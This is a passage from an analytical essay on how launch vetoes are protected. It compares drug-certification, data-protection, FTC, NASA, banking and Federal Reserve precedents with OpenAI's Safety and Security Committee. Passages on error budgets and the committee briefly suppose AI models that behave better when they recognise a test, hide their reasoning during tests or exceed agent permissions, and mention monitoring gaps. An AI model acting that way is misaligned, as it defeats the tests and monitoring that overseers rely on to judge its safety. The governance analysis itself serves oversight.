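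The QP has to answer the fairly narrow question of whether the company made and checked the batch as the law and the drug's marketing authorisation require. Regulators have already decided whether the drug is safe enough to sell. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), the official guidance on certification, accepts that a QP has to rely on the company's own quality system for much of the evidence.

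An executive can't make an obliging assistant the Qualified Person (QP). According to PharmTech's *The Role of the Qualified Person in European Pharmaceutical Regulations*, the national authority must register or approve each QP, who also needs practical experience in testing medicines. Countries may suspend a QP who faces disciplinary proceedings for neglecting their duties, so a QP who signs carelessly puts their own career at risk.

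The QP's position looks much weaker when it comes to appointment and removal. The manufacturer chooses and pays the QP, and the directive doesn't forbid it from finding another. A manufacturer with the right qualifications may also act as its own QP. But a replacement would take the same personal risk by signing, and only members of a small profession can sign. This design may be practical for a company where everyone ultimately works for the chief executive, since it doesn't depend on one employee being impossible to fire.

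AI companies could copy only part of the Qualified Person (QP) system used for drugs. A reviewer could certify that staff had run every test in the safety framework and that the results were below the company's thresholds. Someone else would have to decide whether those were the right tests and thresholds, as drug regulators do before a QP sees the first batch.

### Protection without the power to stop anything

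Many organisations that handle personal data in Europe must appoint a data protection officer. *Position of the data protection officer*, Article 38 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives this person unusually good protection. The organisation must involve the officer early in anything that concerns personal data and provide resources and access. It may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management.

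The officer advises and monitors but has no veto. Managers who have heard the advice may go ahead anyway, so there is no refusal to protect, even though K is low.

The ban on dismissal also has limits. In *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), a case before the CJEU, the EU's highest court, a company had removed its data protection officer from the post, arguing that it conflicted with his role as chair of the works council, which represents employees. The court held that a country may make dismissal harder than the GDPR does, but not so hard that an officer who can't act independently stays in the job. It left the German courts to decide whether this officer had a conflict, which would depend on whether his other duties involved deciding why and how the company processed personal data.

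CMS's *CJEU issues landmark ruling on DPO dismissals and conflicts of interest* also discusses the earlier *Leistritz* case, in which the court read the GDPR's ban as covering dismissals connected with the data protection officer's tasks. An employer can still give another reason, and the two sides then have to argue about which reason is the real one. Tomek Korbak and OpenAI are in much the same position over his dismissal.

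The largest online platforms have a comparable official, the head of compliance. Under Article 41 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, in the chapter *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, this official reports directly to the management body, may warn it about risks, and can't be removed without its prior approval. An angry product executive therefore can't fire the head of compliance alone. This protection is weaker if the chief executive dominates the management body.

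The European Union also makes these platforms assess the risks of any feature likely to have a critical impact before they deploy it. A platform that finds a serious risk has other legal duties to reduce it, but its compliance head has no right to block the feature.

### Facebook's privacy committee

In 2019, Facebook agreed to new privacy controls after the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused it of breaking an earlier order. The FTC said these would end Mark Zuckerberg's "unfettered control" over privacy decisions. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) sets out the details, and it protects reviewers from the chief executive more than most safety frameworks do.

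The order requires a privacy committee of independent directors. Facebook needs the committee's approval to appoint the officers who run its privacy programme, and a majority vote of the committee to remove them. A separate nominating committee, also independent, controls who joins or leaves the privacy committee. An outside assessor checks the programme and meets the privacy committee every quarter without management present. The assessor may not rely primarily on management's assertions.

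The order also protects the committee's members from shareholders. Removing one for good-faith privacy work takes two thirds of the shareholder votes, so Zuckerberg, who controlled a majority but less than two thirds, could not do it alone. The same threshold applies if shareholders give another reason to get around the rule, so the order covers the kind of dispute about motives that the GDPR leaves to the courts.

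Despite these protections, the order doesn't expressly forbid Facebook to launch a product that its privacy reviewers rejected. It requires a privacy review of each new or modified product before launch, with a record of whether the reviewers approved it, approved it with conditions or rejected it. A rejection would go into a quarterly report to Zuckerberg and the assessor, and the FTC could ask for a copy. Ignoring the rejection would therefore be embarrassing and perhaps legally dangerous, but the reviewers would still have to rely on someone else to stop the launch.

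Zuckerberg must personally certify each quarter that the privacy programme complies with the order, which puts some risk on the executive who wants the product. He may base the certification on his own knowledge, summaries of the reviews and certificates from subordinates. Hunton's *How Facebook's $5 Billion FTC Settlement Is Shaping Compliance* quotes Rohit Chopra, one of two commissioners who dissented, calling the settlement "a gift of immunity" for officers and directors who had failed to ensure compliance with the earlier order.

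The FTC later proposed findings that Facebook had broken the new order too. One was that Facebook had broken a promise to cut off apps' access to users' data after 90 days without use. According to the proposed findings, this began in 2018, before the new controls were in place, and the controls apparently didn't catch it straight away. Proposed findings aren't final, and we can't tell from one failure how many others the committee prevented.

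### NASA after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way home in February 2003, killing seven people. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found overconfident shuttle managers and a safety culture under strain. It had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation, very different from the "silent safety" system that investigators found after the Challenger accident.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended a technical authority, independent of the shuttle programme, that would control technical requirements and any waivers of them. This would have addressed a weakness exposed by the Challenger accident, the booster manager's power to waive a launch constraint. One model was SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety programme. A witness testifying about the Board's work explained that programmes would need the separate authority's approval to waive a specification,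 according to a transcript published by the Department of Energy.

Harold Gehman, the Board's chairman, gave Congress a good reason for building this into the organisation. NASA's leaders had just dealt with a dispute over whether to send a crew to the International Space Station. SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization* reported that Gehman didn't want to depend on management stepping in a year or so later, "when cost and schedule pressures have resumed". Right after an accident, managers will listen to almost anyone in safety, so that is a poor time to judge whether reviewers need formal power.

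Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005) reported that about six months earlier, NASA had given its chief engineer, by then Rex Geveden, a role in approving shuttle launches, with management and funding separate from the shuttle programme's. A new administrator took over in 2005, and after the first shuttle flight since the Columbia accident, he and the chief engineer moved technical authority back into NASA's existing engineering organisations. This may have been sensible, since those engineers were closer to the evidence. But it also shows that an agency's leaders can redesign an independent authority within a couple of years of a fatal accident if nothing outside the agency prevents them.

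NASA kept technical authority in the new form. According to its *Technical Authority FAQs*, separate authorities cover engineering, safety and health. Anyone who strongly disagrees with a decision can also formally dissent. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* explain that the dissenter asks for the disagreement to be recorded and for higher management to decide. Both would have been useful the night before the Challenger launch.

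The table sets the five gatekeepers against the conditions.

| Condition | Qualified Person | Data protection officer | Platform compliance head | Facebook privacy officers | NASA technical authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive can't appoint or remove the holder | No, but regulators vet the holder | Partly; no dismissal for doing the job | Partly; management body must approve removal | Yes; board committee has to agree | Independent of project managers, not of NASA's head |
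| No launch without a signature | Yes | No | No | No, but a review must come first | Needed for waivers of technical requirements |
| Own staff and information | Relies largely on the company's quality system | Yes | Yes | Yes, plus an outside assessor | Yes, at first with separate funding |
| Written scope | Every batch | Personal data | Legal compliance and major risks | New or modified products and practices | Technical requirements |
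| Override from above, with reasons | None; another QP would have to sign | No refusal to override | No refusal to override | No stated procedure | Higher management decides recorded dissents |
| Protection or liability | Liability | Protection | Limited protection from removal | Protection; chief executive certifies compliance | Some protection from a separate reporting line |

None of them meets all six conditions. The officials at Facebook are the best protected, but they have no express right to stop a launch. The QP does have that right but works for the manufacturer. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has neither the Facebook officials' protection nor an express right to stop a launch.

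### Risk officers at American banks

Research on banks offers some evidence on whether a gatekeeper's standing changes what an organisation does. Ellul and Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2012, published in the Journal of Finance in 2013) covers 72 listed American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

Ellul and Yerramilli gave each bank a score for every year from 1994 to 2009. Four parts of the score concerned the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive, whether they were among the five highest-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two concerned the board's risk committee: whether any independent member had worked in finance, and whether it met more often than average. They combined the six measures using a standard statistical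 method that gives the most weight to measures that move together.

The outcome was tail risk, a bank's average share price loss on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 5.4% lower tail risk the following year, or 13.2% lower when each bank was compared only with itself. That would reduce the average loss on those days from 4.7% to about 4.4% or 4.1%. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher before the financial crisis had 10.64% lower tail risk during it.

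These differences are useful but not huge, and it is hard to tell what caused them. A bank that becomes more cautious may take fewer risks and also promote its risk officer because of that caution. Comparing each bank with itself over time accounts for lasting differences in culture, but not for changes in how cautious a bank is.

Ellul and Yerramilli tested whether changes in banks' appetite for risk could explain the link between stronger risk controls and lower risk. They predicted each bank's risk-control score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their controls between 1998 and 2000, since those banks' reforms shouldn't directly affect its risk years later. They still found that stronger controls went with lower risk, and they got the same result when they allowed for a bank's past risk affecting both its present risk and its controls. However, banks of similar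 size may face the same regulators and markets, so the predicted scores could reflect those influences as well as risk controls. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude only that changes in appetite for risk can't entirely explain the results.

Ellul and Yerramilli also separated the risk officer's relative pay from the quality of the board committee, and found that lower tail risk during the crisis was associated mainly with a better committee. When they compared each bank with itself over a longer period, neither measure had a statistically significant effect on its own. So the people above the reviewer may matter at least as much as the reviewer's rank. That fits the earlier calculation, in which q depended heavily on how readily the board granted overrides. The study measured risk officers' standing, but not whether any of them could veto a trade.

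Studying a change in the law avoids part of the problem, because individual banks don't choose it. *Regulatory Burden and Bank Risk* (Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz, 2022) covers 91 bank holding companies before and after Congress loosened several rules in 2018. The large banks that benefited took more risk, which suggests the rules had been restraining them. Their profits also rose and their compliance costs fell. The law changed several things at once, so the study can't show what any single safeguard did.

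### A president and the Federal Reserve

Formal independence doesn't stop people from expecting pressure to work. The US Federal Reserve sets interest rates without needing the president's approval, and during Donald Trump's first term the law let a president remove its governors only for cause. Trump still attacked the Fed repeatedly on Twitter for keeping rates too high. *Threats to Central Bank Independence* (Bianchi, Kind and Kung, 2019) used those tweets to measure whether investors expected the Fed to give in.

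Bianchi and colleagues looked at federal funds futures, contracts whose prices reflect the interest rate traders expect in a given month. If traders had thought the Fed was immune to pressure, a tweet demanding lower rates shouldn't have changed the price. They compared prices just before each tweet with prices five minutes later, and dropped tweets that coincided with related news.

The expected rate fell by an average of 0.26 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per tweet. The Fed usually moves rates by 25 basis points, so this is roughly equivalent to a 1-percentage-point rise in the probability of a cut. Over a full day, the average fall was 2.15 basis points, equivalent to an 8.6-percentage-point rise in that probability, although a longer window also includes more unrelated news. Contracts that expired before the Fed's next meeting hardly moved, as one would expect if traders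 were reacting to what the Fed might do at a future meeting.

Traders might also have expected lower rates because the tweets made them expect a weaker economy, but share prices rose after the tweets, which makes this less likely. Bianchi and colleagues also found signs that actual monetary policy loosened afterwards, though their evidence is less direct.

This study is probably the closest anyone has come to measuring q while a leader is talking. It supports the argument's first premise in a setting where the leader couldn't simply overrule the decision. It is also evidence against the idea that formal independence protects officials fully, since traders who believed that would have ignored the tweets. But the study measures the beliefs of traders, which may differ from those of the officials who set rates. The effect of a single tweet was also far smaller than the fall from 0.6 to 0.27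 in the invented example. The Fed's legal protection may have prevented most of the effect, but the study has no unprotected central bank for comparison.

Pressure can also have no visible effect. Bianchi and colleagues found that interest rates fell substantially after Presidents Johnson and Reagan publicly criticised the Fed, but that the Fed did not change course when a Treasury official criticised it under the first President Bush. They suggest the Fed may have wanted to demonstrate its independence. A reviewer with a secure job might likewise refuse more firmly after a chief executive's speech, to avoid looking weak.

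Investors also reacted to the prospect of removal. In July 2025, reports that Trump might fire the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, almost immediately pushed down shares, short-term bond yields and the dollar (Scheid, 2025). Markets calmed when Trump said he had no immediate plans to fire him. Legal protection against removal apparently reassured investors only while they expected it to hold.

### A veto by rule

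Another way to protect a veto is to leave a leader nobody to pressure. Google does something similar for ordinary reliability. Deploying changes causes most outages of Google's services, so the engineers who keep a service running tend to clash with the developers who want to change it (Roth, 2015). Google settles much of that argument with a number it calls an error budget.

The company sets a target, such as having a service work 99.9% of the time. The remaining 0.1% is the budget for failure. Over 30 days, or 43,200 minutes, the service may fail for 43.2 minutes, which is the monthly figure in Google's *Availability Table*. If it goes down for 30 minutes on the 3rd and another 15 on the 12th, the total of 45 minutes exceeds the budget, so launches stop.

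*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out such a rule for an online game, counting failed requests instead of minutes. If a million requests arrive in four weeks, a 99.9% target allows 1,000 errors. Once the service exceeds its budget, the team halts all releases except security fixes and repairs for the most urgent problems until the service is back within its target.

The engineer who enforces the freeze only has to read a number, so K is close to zero, and nothing the chief executive says changes how many requests failed. People can still argue over what counts as a failure, so Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* goes too far in claiming that error budgets eliminate the structural tension between the two teams. In Thurgood's policy, the chief technology officer settles such disputes, and somebody also has to choose the target. But a leader who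 wants to weaken the rule has to change a number that both teams can see.

Google Cloud (2018) warned that if developers keep writing features during a long freeze, the changes pile up and some will almost inevitably break when releases resume. An AI company that held back six months of changes and then launched them together might face a similar problem.

Setting a budget also means accepting some failure. Google engineers writing in Communications of the ACM argued that 100% reliability is usually the wrong target because users can't notice the last fraction of a percent, but they made exceptions for antilock brakes and pacemakers. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon belongs with those exceptions, since no rate of attacks would be acceptable.

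Disasters are also too rare for a company to estimate their risk reliably from its launch record. If every launch carried a 3% chance of catastrophe, a company would still have about a 5% chance of completing 100 launches without one. A clean record of 100 launches therefore can't rule out a 3% risk, which almost everyone would consider far too high. To rule out a risk of one in 10,000 with the same confidence, the company would need about 30,000 clean launches. These calculations hold only if every launch is equally risky, which isn't the case when each model is more capable than the last.

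A company could instead track warning signs and failed precautions. It might forbid launches if its monitors had missed more than 0.1% of test runs in the past month, or if agents had exceeded their permissions more than a set number of times. Tracking how many runs were monitored would have revealed the gap in OpenAI's monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in, without anyone needing to email an executive.

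Measures of dangerous behaviour are easier to manipulate than downtime, because users notice when a service fails but not when a company stops looking for dangerous behaviour. A model that recognises a test may also behave better during it. These measures would therefore work best as an automatic minimum requirement for launch, with a reviewer free to refuse even when the results look fine.

### Objections to strong vetoes

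The most serious objection is that a strong veto makes reviewers too cautious. A reviewer who approves a harmful product may end up in court, but if the reviewer blocks a harmless one, usually nobody finds out that it was harmless. The company loses sales, and people who would have used the product go without it. The banks that Congress freed from some rules earned more, so the restraint had cost them money, even if it was worth it.

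A good override procedure addresses much of this. The board can launch over the reviewer's refusal if it writes down why. The reviewer should also have to state what evidence would change the decision, so that a refusal doesn't become an indefinite delay. Exempting security fixes, as Google does, prevents a veto from keeping a dangerous flaw in place.

The risk that reviewers will be too cautious counts more against holding them personally liable than against protecting them from punishment. A pharmaceutical Qualified Person (QP) can usually tell when approving a batch would be wrong, because the batch has to match a written standard. AI safety tests are much less settled, so a reviewer who might be personally liable for an unforeseeable harm has a good reason to approve nothing. For now, AI companies should probably protect reviewers from punishment and reserve penalties for clear misconduct,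 such as hiding a test result.

A veto can also help everyone else avoid blame. Product managers may stop looking for problems because finding them is now the reviewer's job, and after an accident an executive can say that safety staff approved the launch. The solution is to require the executive to sign too. Facebook's order requires this for the privacy programme as a whole, though Zuckerberg may rely on summaries and subordinates, which makes his signature less of a personal commitment. An AI company could go further by having its chief executive sign a short statement of the main remaining risks for each launch.

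Capture is harder to deal with, because protection can make it worse. A reviewer who spends years working with the product teams may come to see risks as they do, and the protections that make a brave reviewer hard to remove would also protect this one. A reviewer might also use the veto for a purpose unrelated to safety, such as delaying an internal rival's project. Fixed terms would help, as would an outside assessor who talks to the board without management present. The *X-FAB Dresden* judgment is also useful, since it allows strong protection against dismissal, except for an officer who can no longer act independently. None of this would fully prevent the normalisation of deviance that Diane Vaughan found at NASA, because safety staff can also come to see deviations as normal.

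The last objection is that companies will move work outside the veto's scope. They can call a launch a test, divide it into changes too small for review or let a partner release the product. A stronger veto gives them more reason to do so. The written scope should therefore depend on what a product does and who can use it, whatever the company calls it. The reviewer should decide whether a launch is covered, and the product team can appeal to the same body that hears requests for an override. Facebook's order applies to "each new or modified product, service, or practice", and its privacy programme also covers WhatsApp.

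Even a well-drafted veto over launches doesn't cover internal deployment, and it may encourage a company to keep its riskiest models for its own staff. Extending the veto to internal use would fix this, but reviewers would then have to approve much more work, including experiments that safety researchers need to run on dangerous models. A company could reduce this work by requiring approval only when an internal model gets access to the internet, the company's own code or the systems that monitor the model.

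## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and similar bodies at other labs

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) comes fairly close to holding a veto over launches. It can require the company to hold back a model, and no published rule lets the chief executive overrule it. The committee has formally asked for a delay at least twice. However, OpenAI has not published the documents that define the committee's powers in detail, and the committee depends on the company for much of its information.

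### From advisers to overseers

OpenAI's board set up the committee on 28 May 2024, the same month that Jan Leike and the co-founder Ilya Sutskever left the company. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman, and the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five employees also joined, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness and security. Altman and people who worked under him therefore made up six of the nine original members. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, where Altman also had a seat. Fortune (2024) suggested that his role might attract scrutiny, given Leike's recent comments about the company's priorities.

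The committee's first job was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, joined that summer, when OpenAI still listed Altman, its chief executive, as a member. On 16 September the company published the results of the review, which included a recommendation that the committee become independent. Kolter became chair, with D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general, as the other members. OpenAI didn't list Altman as a member in the announcement, but it didn't say he was leaving either.

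The new committee received briefings from management on the safety tests for major releases. It could also delay a release, but OpenAI wrote that it would hold this authority "along with the full board", which still included Altman. In February 2025 OpenAI described the power as the committee's own, though it may only have shortened its earlier wording. Whether the committee could delay a release without the full board is probably specified in a written consent that the board adopted on 15 September 2024, the day before the announcement, but that document isn't public.

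### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, agreed not to object to the change in return for a list of commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains four that matter most for launches:

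- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The company must sign a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over its actions relating to safety and security.
- The SSC can require protective measures, up to halting a release, even if the company's risk thresholds would allow the release.
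- The SSC's chair must sit on the Foundation's board and may not sit on the company's. The chair may attend the company's board meetings and receives the information that its directors regularly get.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes largely the same terms.

The third commitment lets the committee delay or stop a release even when the model stays under every threshold, a power that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't give anyone below the chief executive. Suppose Heron, the imaginary OpenAI model, stays under every threshold, the Safety Advisory Group recommends a launch, and Altman approves it. The committee then notices that Heron sometimes hides its reasoning during tests, which none of the thresholds measures. It can demand better monitoring before the release, or stop the release. Altman can't object that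 Heron passed, and the company's directors can't object that a delay would hurt the share price.

Directors could still argue for speed. A director may sincerely believe that a useful model benefits humanity sooner if it launches sooner, or that OpenAI can pursue its mission only if it keeps up with its rivals. The rule about considering only the mission excludes greed as a reason for hurrying, but it allows most of the other reasons people give.

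If Altman released Heron anyway, the company would presumably be breaking its contract with the Foundation. California could also sue OpenAI over the memorandum, which neither side can end without the other's written consent. This makes the committee's power much harder to remove than a clause in a safety framework, which OpenAI's leadership can rewrite. The protection still has a gap, because the Foundation must notify California's attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority but isn't expressly required to get the attorney general's agreement.

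The approval right is also vague. The memorandum defines it as "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, but the public doesn't know what that practice was. If the committee used to approve each major model before release, the company now needs its approval, but the contract may preserve only briefings and occasional objections if that was all the committee's role involved. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), which criticized the restructuring as a whole, called the approval rights the most important improvement on OpenAI's original plan. It also warned that the rights were either poorly defined or defined in documents that outsiders couldn't read.

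### Two formal requests

The best evidence of how the committee works comes from Kolter, who testified on 12 May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the trial transcript, which Not For Private Gain quotes, he said that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had asked many other times for information or more data before its final review, which had also delayed a model. He said there had been no pushback.

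Kolter testified under oath, and the group quoting him has no reason to flatter OpenAI. But his testimony helped OpenAI's case. Musk was accusing the company of abandoning its nonprofit purpose, and the existence of a nonprofit committee that could delay launches helped rebut that accusation.

The two formal requests are limited evidence that the committee can block a launch, even though management resisted neither. If management resisted half of all such requests, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it resisted neither of these two. The committee may also have picked cases where it expected management to agree, which would fit the reviewer's bet. And it made requests rather than refusing to allow a launch. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company wanted to launch on the original date but felt it had no choice, or was already partly inclined to wait.

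The informal delays may be the stronger evidence. The committee's questions can hold up a launch only if the company waits until they have been asked. If Kolter is right, the company does wait in practice, which it doesn't have to do for the Safety Advisory Group. The SSC could then delay a launch without the confrontation that a formal refusal would cause. This helps a committee of outsiders, who will often be unsure whether a test result is alarming and can ask for more data at little risk to themselves.

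The testimony leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long, and what worried it, so the public has little basis for judging these cases. It is also unclear whether the two requests came before or after the agreements with the attorneys general, so they can't show whether the stronger powers changed anything.

### The committee and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The model should have been the committee's hardest case so far, because the company had no ready-made standard for a model at the Critical level.

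A TechCrunch report from September 2026, republished in Ukrainian by InternetUA, described the committee as having the final say over whether OpenAI releases new models such as Astra. If so, the committee either approved Astra's release or didn't object to it, but the description doesn't establish which. The committee might have asked for some of the extra protections that OpenAI announced with the model, or management might have already put them all in place. Kolter had said nothing in public about the recent security incidents, and OpenAI didn't answer TechCrunch's question about what he thought of the company's approach to safety after them.

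The absence of a Critical standard made the committee's job harder, because it had no written test for the safeguards. It also made the job more important, because only the committee had clear authority to say that the safeguards weren't good enough, whatever the framework allowed. Outsiders would therefore learn more from an account of how it reached its decision than from general statements about oversight. The later decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't show how the committee decides, since reports describe it as the company's own choice.

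The committee's role in the Hugging Face incident is also unclear. Its remit covers model development as well as deployment, so it could presumably have asked about the tests before the break-in, even though no launch was imminent. But someone would have had to tell it that the tests were going wrong.

### A new member

On 9 September, six days after Astra's release, Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the OpenAI Foundation's board and the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. The Foundation said he would attend the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer.

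In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote, with unusual bluntness for a new director, that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but stressed that these estimates were subjective. Two weeks later, Altman told the UN Security Council that even a 0.1% risk of catastrophe was unacceptable. Christiano's one-year estimate is 40 times that. His estimate seems to cover AI development in general, so it can't settle whether any one model should launch. But if a committee member believes it, V in the reviewer's bet is very high, and the member has a strong reason to refuse when a test result looks bad.

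He also asked the public to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but the committee he joined currently gives outsiders very little to verify.

The appointment also appears to meet a deadline. The agreements gave OpenAI until late October 2026, a year after the restructuring, to have a second director who served only on the Foundation's board. In its September report, written before the appointment, Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI hadn't named one and that the two directors it added in July sat on both boards. Christiano clearly satisfies Delaware's version, which requires two directors, including the committee's chair, who aren't on the company's board. California's text requires a "current" director, which might be read strictly to mean someone already on the board in 2025. It would be strange to litigate that, since a new director with no seat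 on the company's board is probably more independent than a longtime director who gives one up.

### The committee against the six conditions

The SSC does fairly well on two of the six conditions that make a veto hard to set aside, appointment and protection, but poorly on a third, staff.

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, but Altman can't dismiss the SSC on his own because it belongs to the Foundation's board, where he would have one of eleven seats if nobody has left since Christiano joined. Investors have some influence over the company's board. Not For Private Gain reported that a two-thirds shareholder vote can remove the company's directors, up to a third of them in any twelve months. That board had nine members in September 2026, so investors could have removed three. Three of the SSC's 2024 members also sat on it, and they would have kept their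 Foundation seats if removed, while Kolter and Christiano have no seat on the company's board.

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman, but he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats. Any committee member considering a confrontation will remember that, and it probably influences them more than the formal appointment procedure does.

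Whether a launch needs the committee's signature depends on the secret contract. The phrase "effective approval right" and Kolter's mention of a "final review" both suggest that it does. However, as of September 2026, the Preparedness Framework described the committee as overseeing leadership's decisions and didn't mention its power to halt a release, because OpenAI had last updated the document in April 2025. An employee who looked up the company's procedure would have found this weaker description. This affects the veto's credibility, because staff who don't know about it can't expect it to hold.

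The committee's weakest point is probably staffing. Its members are part-time directors. Kolter runs a university department, and Christiano remains an adviser at a US government centre that evaluates AI models, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and those whose roles it announced mostly work on grants and general operations. Musk's lawyer emphasised this in his closing argument, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

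Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". That is an odd description, because the nonprofit's committee can stop a launch. But he was answering a question about whether the Foundation employed safety researchers, so he may not have meant that it leaves oversight to the company.

OpenAI could fix this without changing any rules. The memorandum requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, models and research access it reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board settles any dispute over what is reasonable. So the committee could ask for five engineers, for example, to rerun the most important tests on each new model. Borrowed engineers would still depend on the company for promotion, which is a reason to hire at least some of them directly.

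The written scope is broad but vague. The committee oversees "safety and security processes and practices" in developing and deploying models, but OpenAI hasn't said publicly what counts as a safety or security issue. A model that could help make a weapon obviously would, but a contract with the military might not. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. If management decides what the committee reviews, it can withhold a matter by calling it commercial, much as Google's leaders kept the Bard decision from their reviewers by calling it an experiment.

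OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee may be able to resist attempts to treat a safety question as purely a business matter. Under the memorandum, the company's directors may consider only the mission on certain matters, including all actions and decisions of the committee's members. If the committee takes up a question, the directors would have trouble claiming afterwards that it was only about business, but the committee has to hear about the question first.

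No published rule specifies who can override the committee. The Foundation's full board is the obvious candidate, since it gave the committee its powers in 2024, and no known rule would require it to record its reasons. The board ranks above the committee but is hardly separate from the company. In September 2026, nine of its ten members also sat on the company's board, and after Christiano's appointment it would be nine of eleven. These directors have to be loyal to the mission in one meeting and weigh the company's wider interests in another, with largely the same people present. OpenAI promised annual training on how to keep the two duties apart, which outside lawyers and the company's own chief compliance officer help to provide.

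Committee members have less to fear than employees do. They don't need Altman's approval for their next job, so K, the penalty for refusing and losing, should be low for most of them. But D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer, and Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. These ties don't show that any director would approve a dangerous model, but they give those directors something to lose if relations with OpenAI worsen.

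Members also face mild liability because they have a legal duty to the Foundation's mission. The attorneys general could in principle intervene if the committee let a dangerous model launch for commercial reasons. That motive would be difficult to prove because the meetings are closed, especially if the directors said they had weighed the evidence and got it wrong.

Not For Private Gain also raised the concern that the committee might favour speed because the Foundation will receive extra shares if the company's share value grows at least tenfold within 15 years. This concern is reasonable for overall strategy but seems exaggerated for single launches. Tenfold growth over 15 years is about 17% a year, and a six-week delay would hardly affect whether the company achieves it. The Foundation's existing stake, worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring, is probably a stronger incentive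 to avoid delays, since a badly received delay could reduce its value immediately.

A chief executive's remark about speed would probably have little direct effect on this committee, whose members know that Altman can't overrule them alone and can ask him what he meant. The remark could do more harm by influencing the people who supply the committee's information. A tester who hears that the review process is a relic might describe a strange result as minor, and the committee would then approve a launch it would have stopped if it had seen the raw logs. Fear of losing a job could have the same effect. Three dismissed safety researchers addressed their October letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, which suggests they thought those bodies needed to hear about the problem. The committee would therefore benefit greatly from having its own staff to read the logs and from regular private meetings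 with testers. OpenAI promised in 2024 that the committee would have regular contact with its safety and security teams, but didn't say whether management would be in the room.

### What outsiders could still learn

OpenAI promised the attorneys general that it would publish a report on progress towards its mission at least once a year. The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, so the first report was due around the end of October 2026. It had not appeared when Not For Private Gain published its September assessment.

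The group asked OpenAI to explain in the report how it interprets "safety and security", what staff and money the committee has, how the committee learns of incidents, and when it has required a delay. It also wanted confirmation that the committee's contractual rights would survive a stock market listing, which OpenAI was planning for 2027 or sooner. This last request may be the most urgent, because a listed company has many more shareholders who will notice a late product. OpenAI should settle the committee's powers before it lists.

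Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed explanation of why the committee delayed a model might reveal a weak safeguard to attackers. But OpenAI could publish the length of each delay and a one-line reason a few months later, and it has no security reason to withhold the contract that defines the approval right.

### Release decisions at other companies

The table compares OpenAI with four other companies. The entries for OpenAI and Anthropic come from their written policies and, for the SSC, from the agreements with the attorneys general. The entries for Google, Microsoft and xAI describe particular launches, so they may not match the companies' current rules. A dash means that the answer isn't in the known accounts of the launch.

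| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can override | Who can dismiss the reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive names | SSC can halt a release; the board can reverse a decision | Leadership appoints the advisory group for one-year terms; rules for removing SSC members aren't public |
| Anthropic | In-house experts, who draft a Risk Report that colleagues criticise | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust can withhold approval of some Risk Reports | Unclear for the Responsible Scaling Officer |
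| Google (Bard, 2023) | Two reviewers, through their director | Senior leaders from product, research and business | — | — |
| Microsoft (GPT-4 in India, 2022) | Safety board shared with OpenAI, which had not cleared the model | Microsoft | Nobody did | — |
| xAI (Grok 4, 2025) | No known reviewer with a right to refuse | Musk | — | — |

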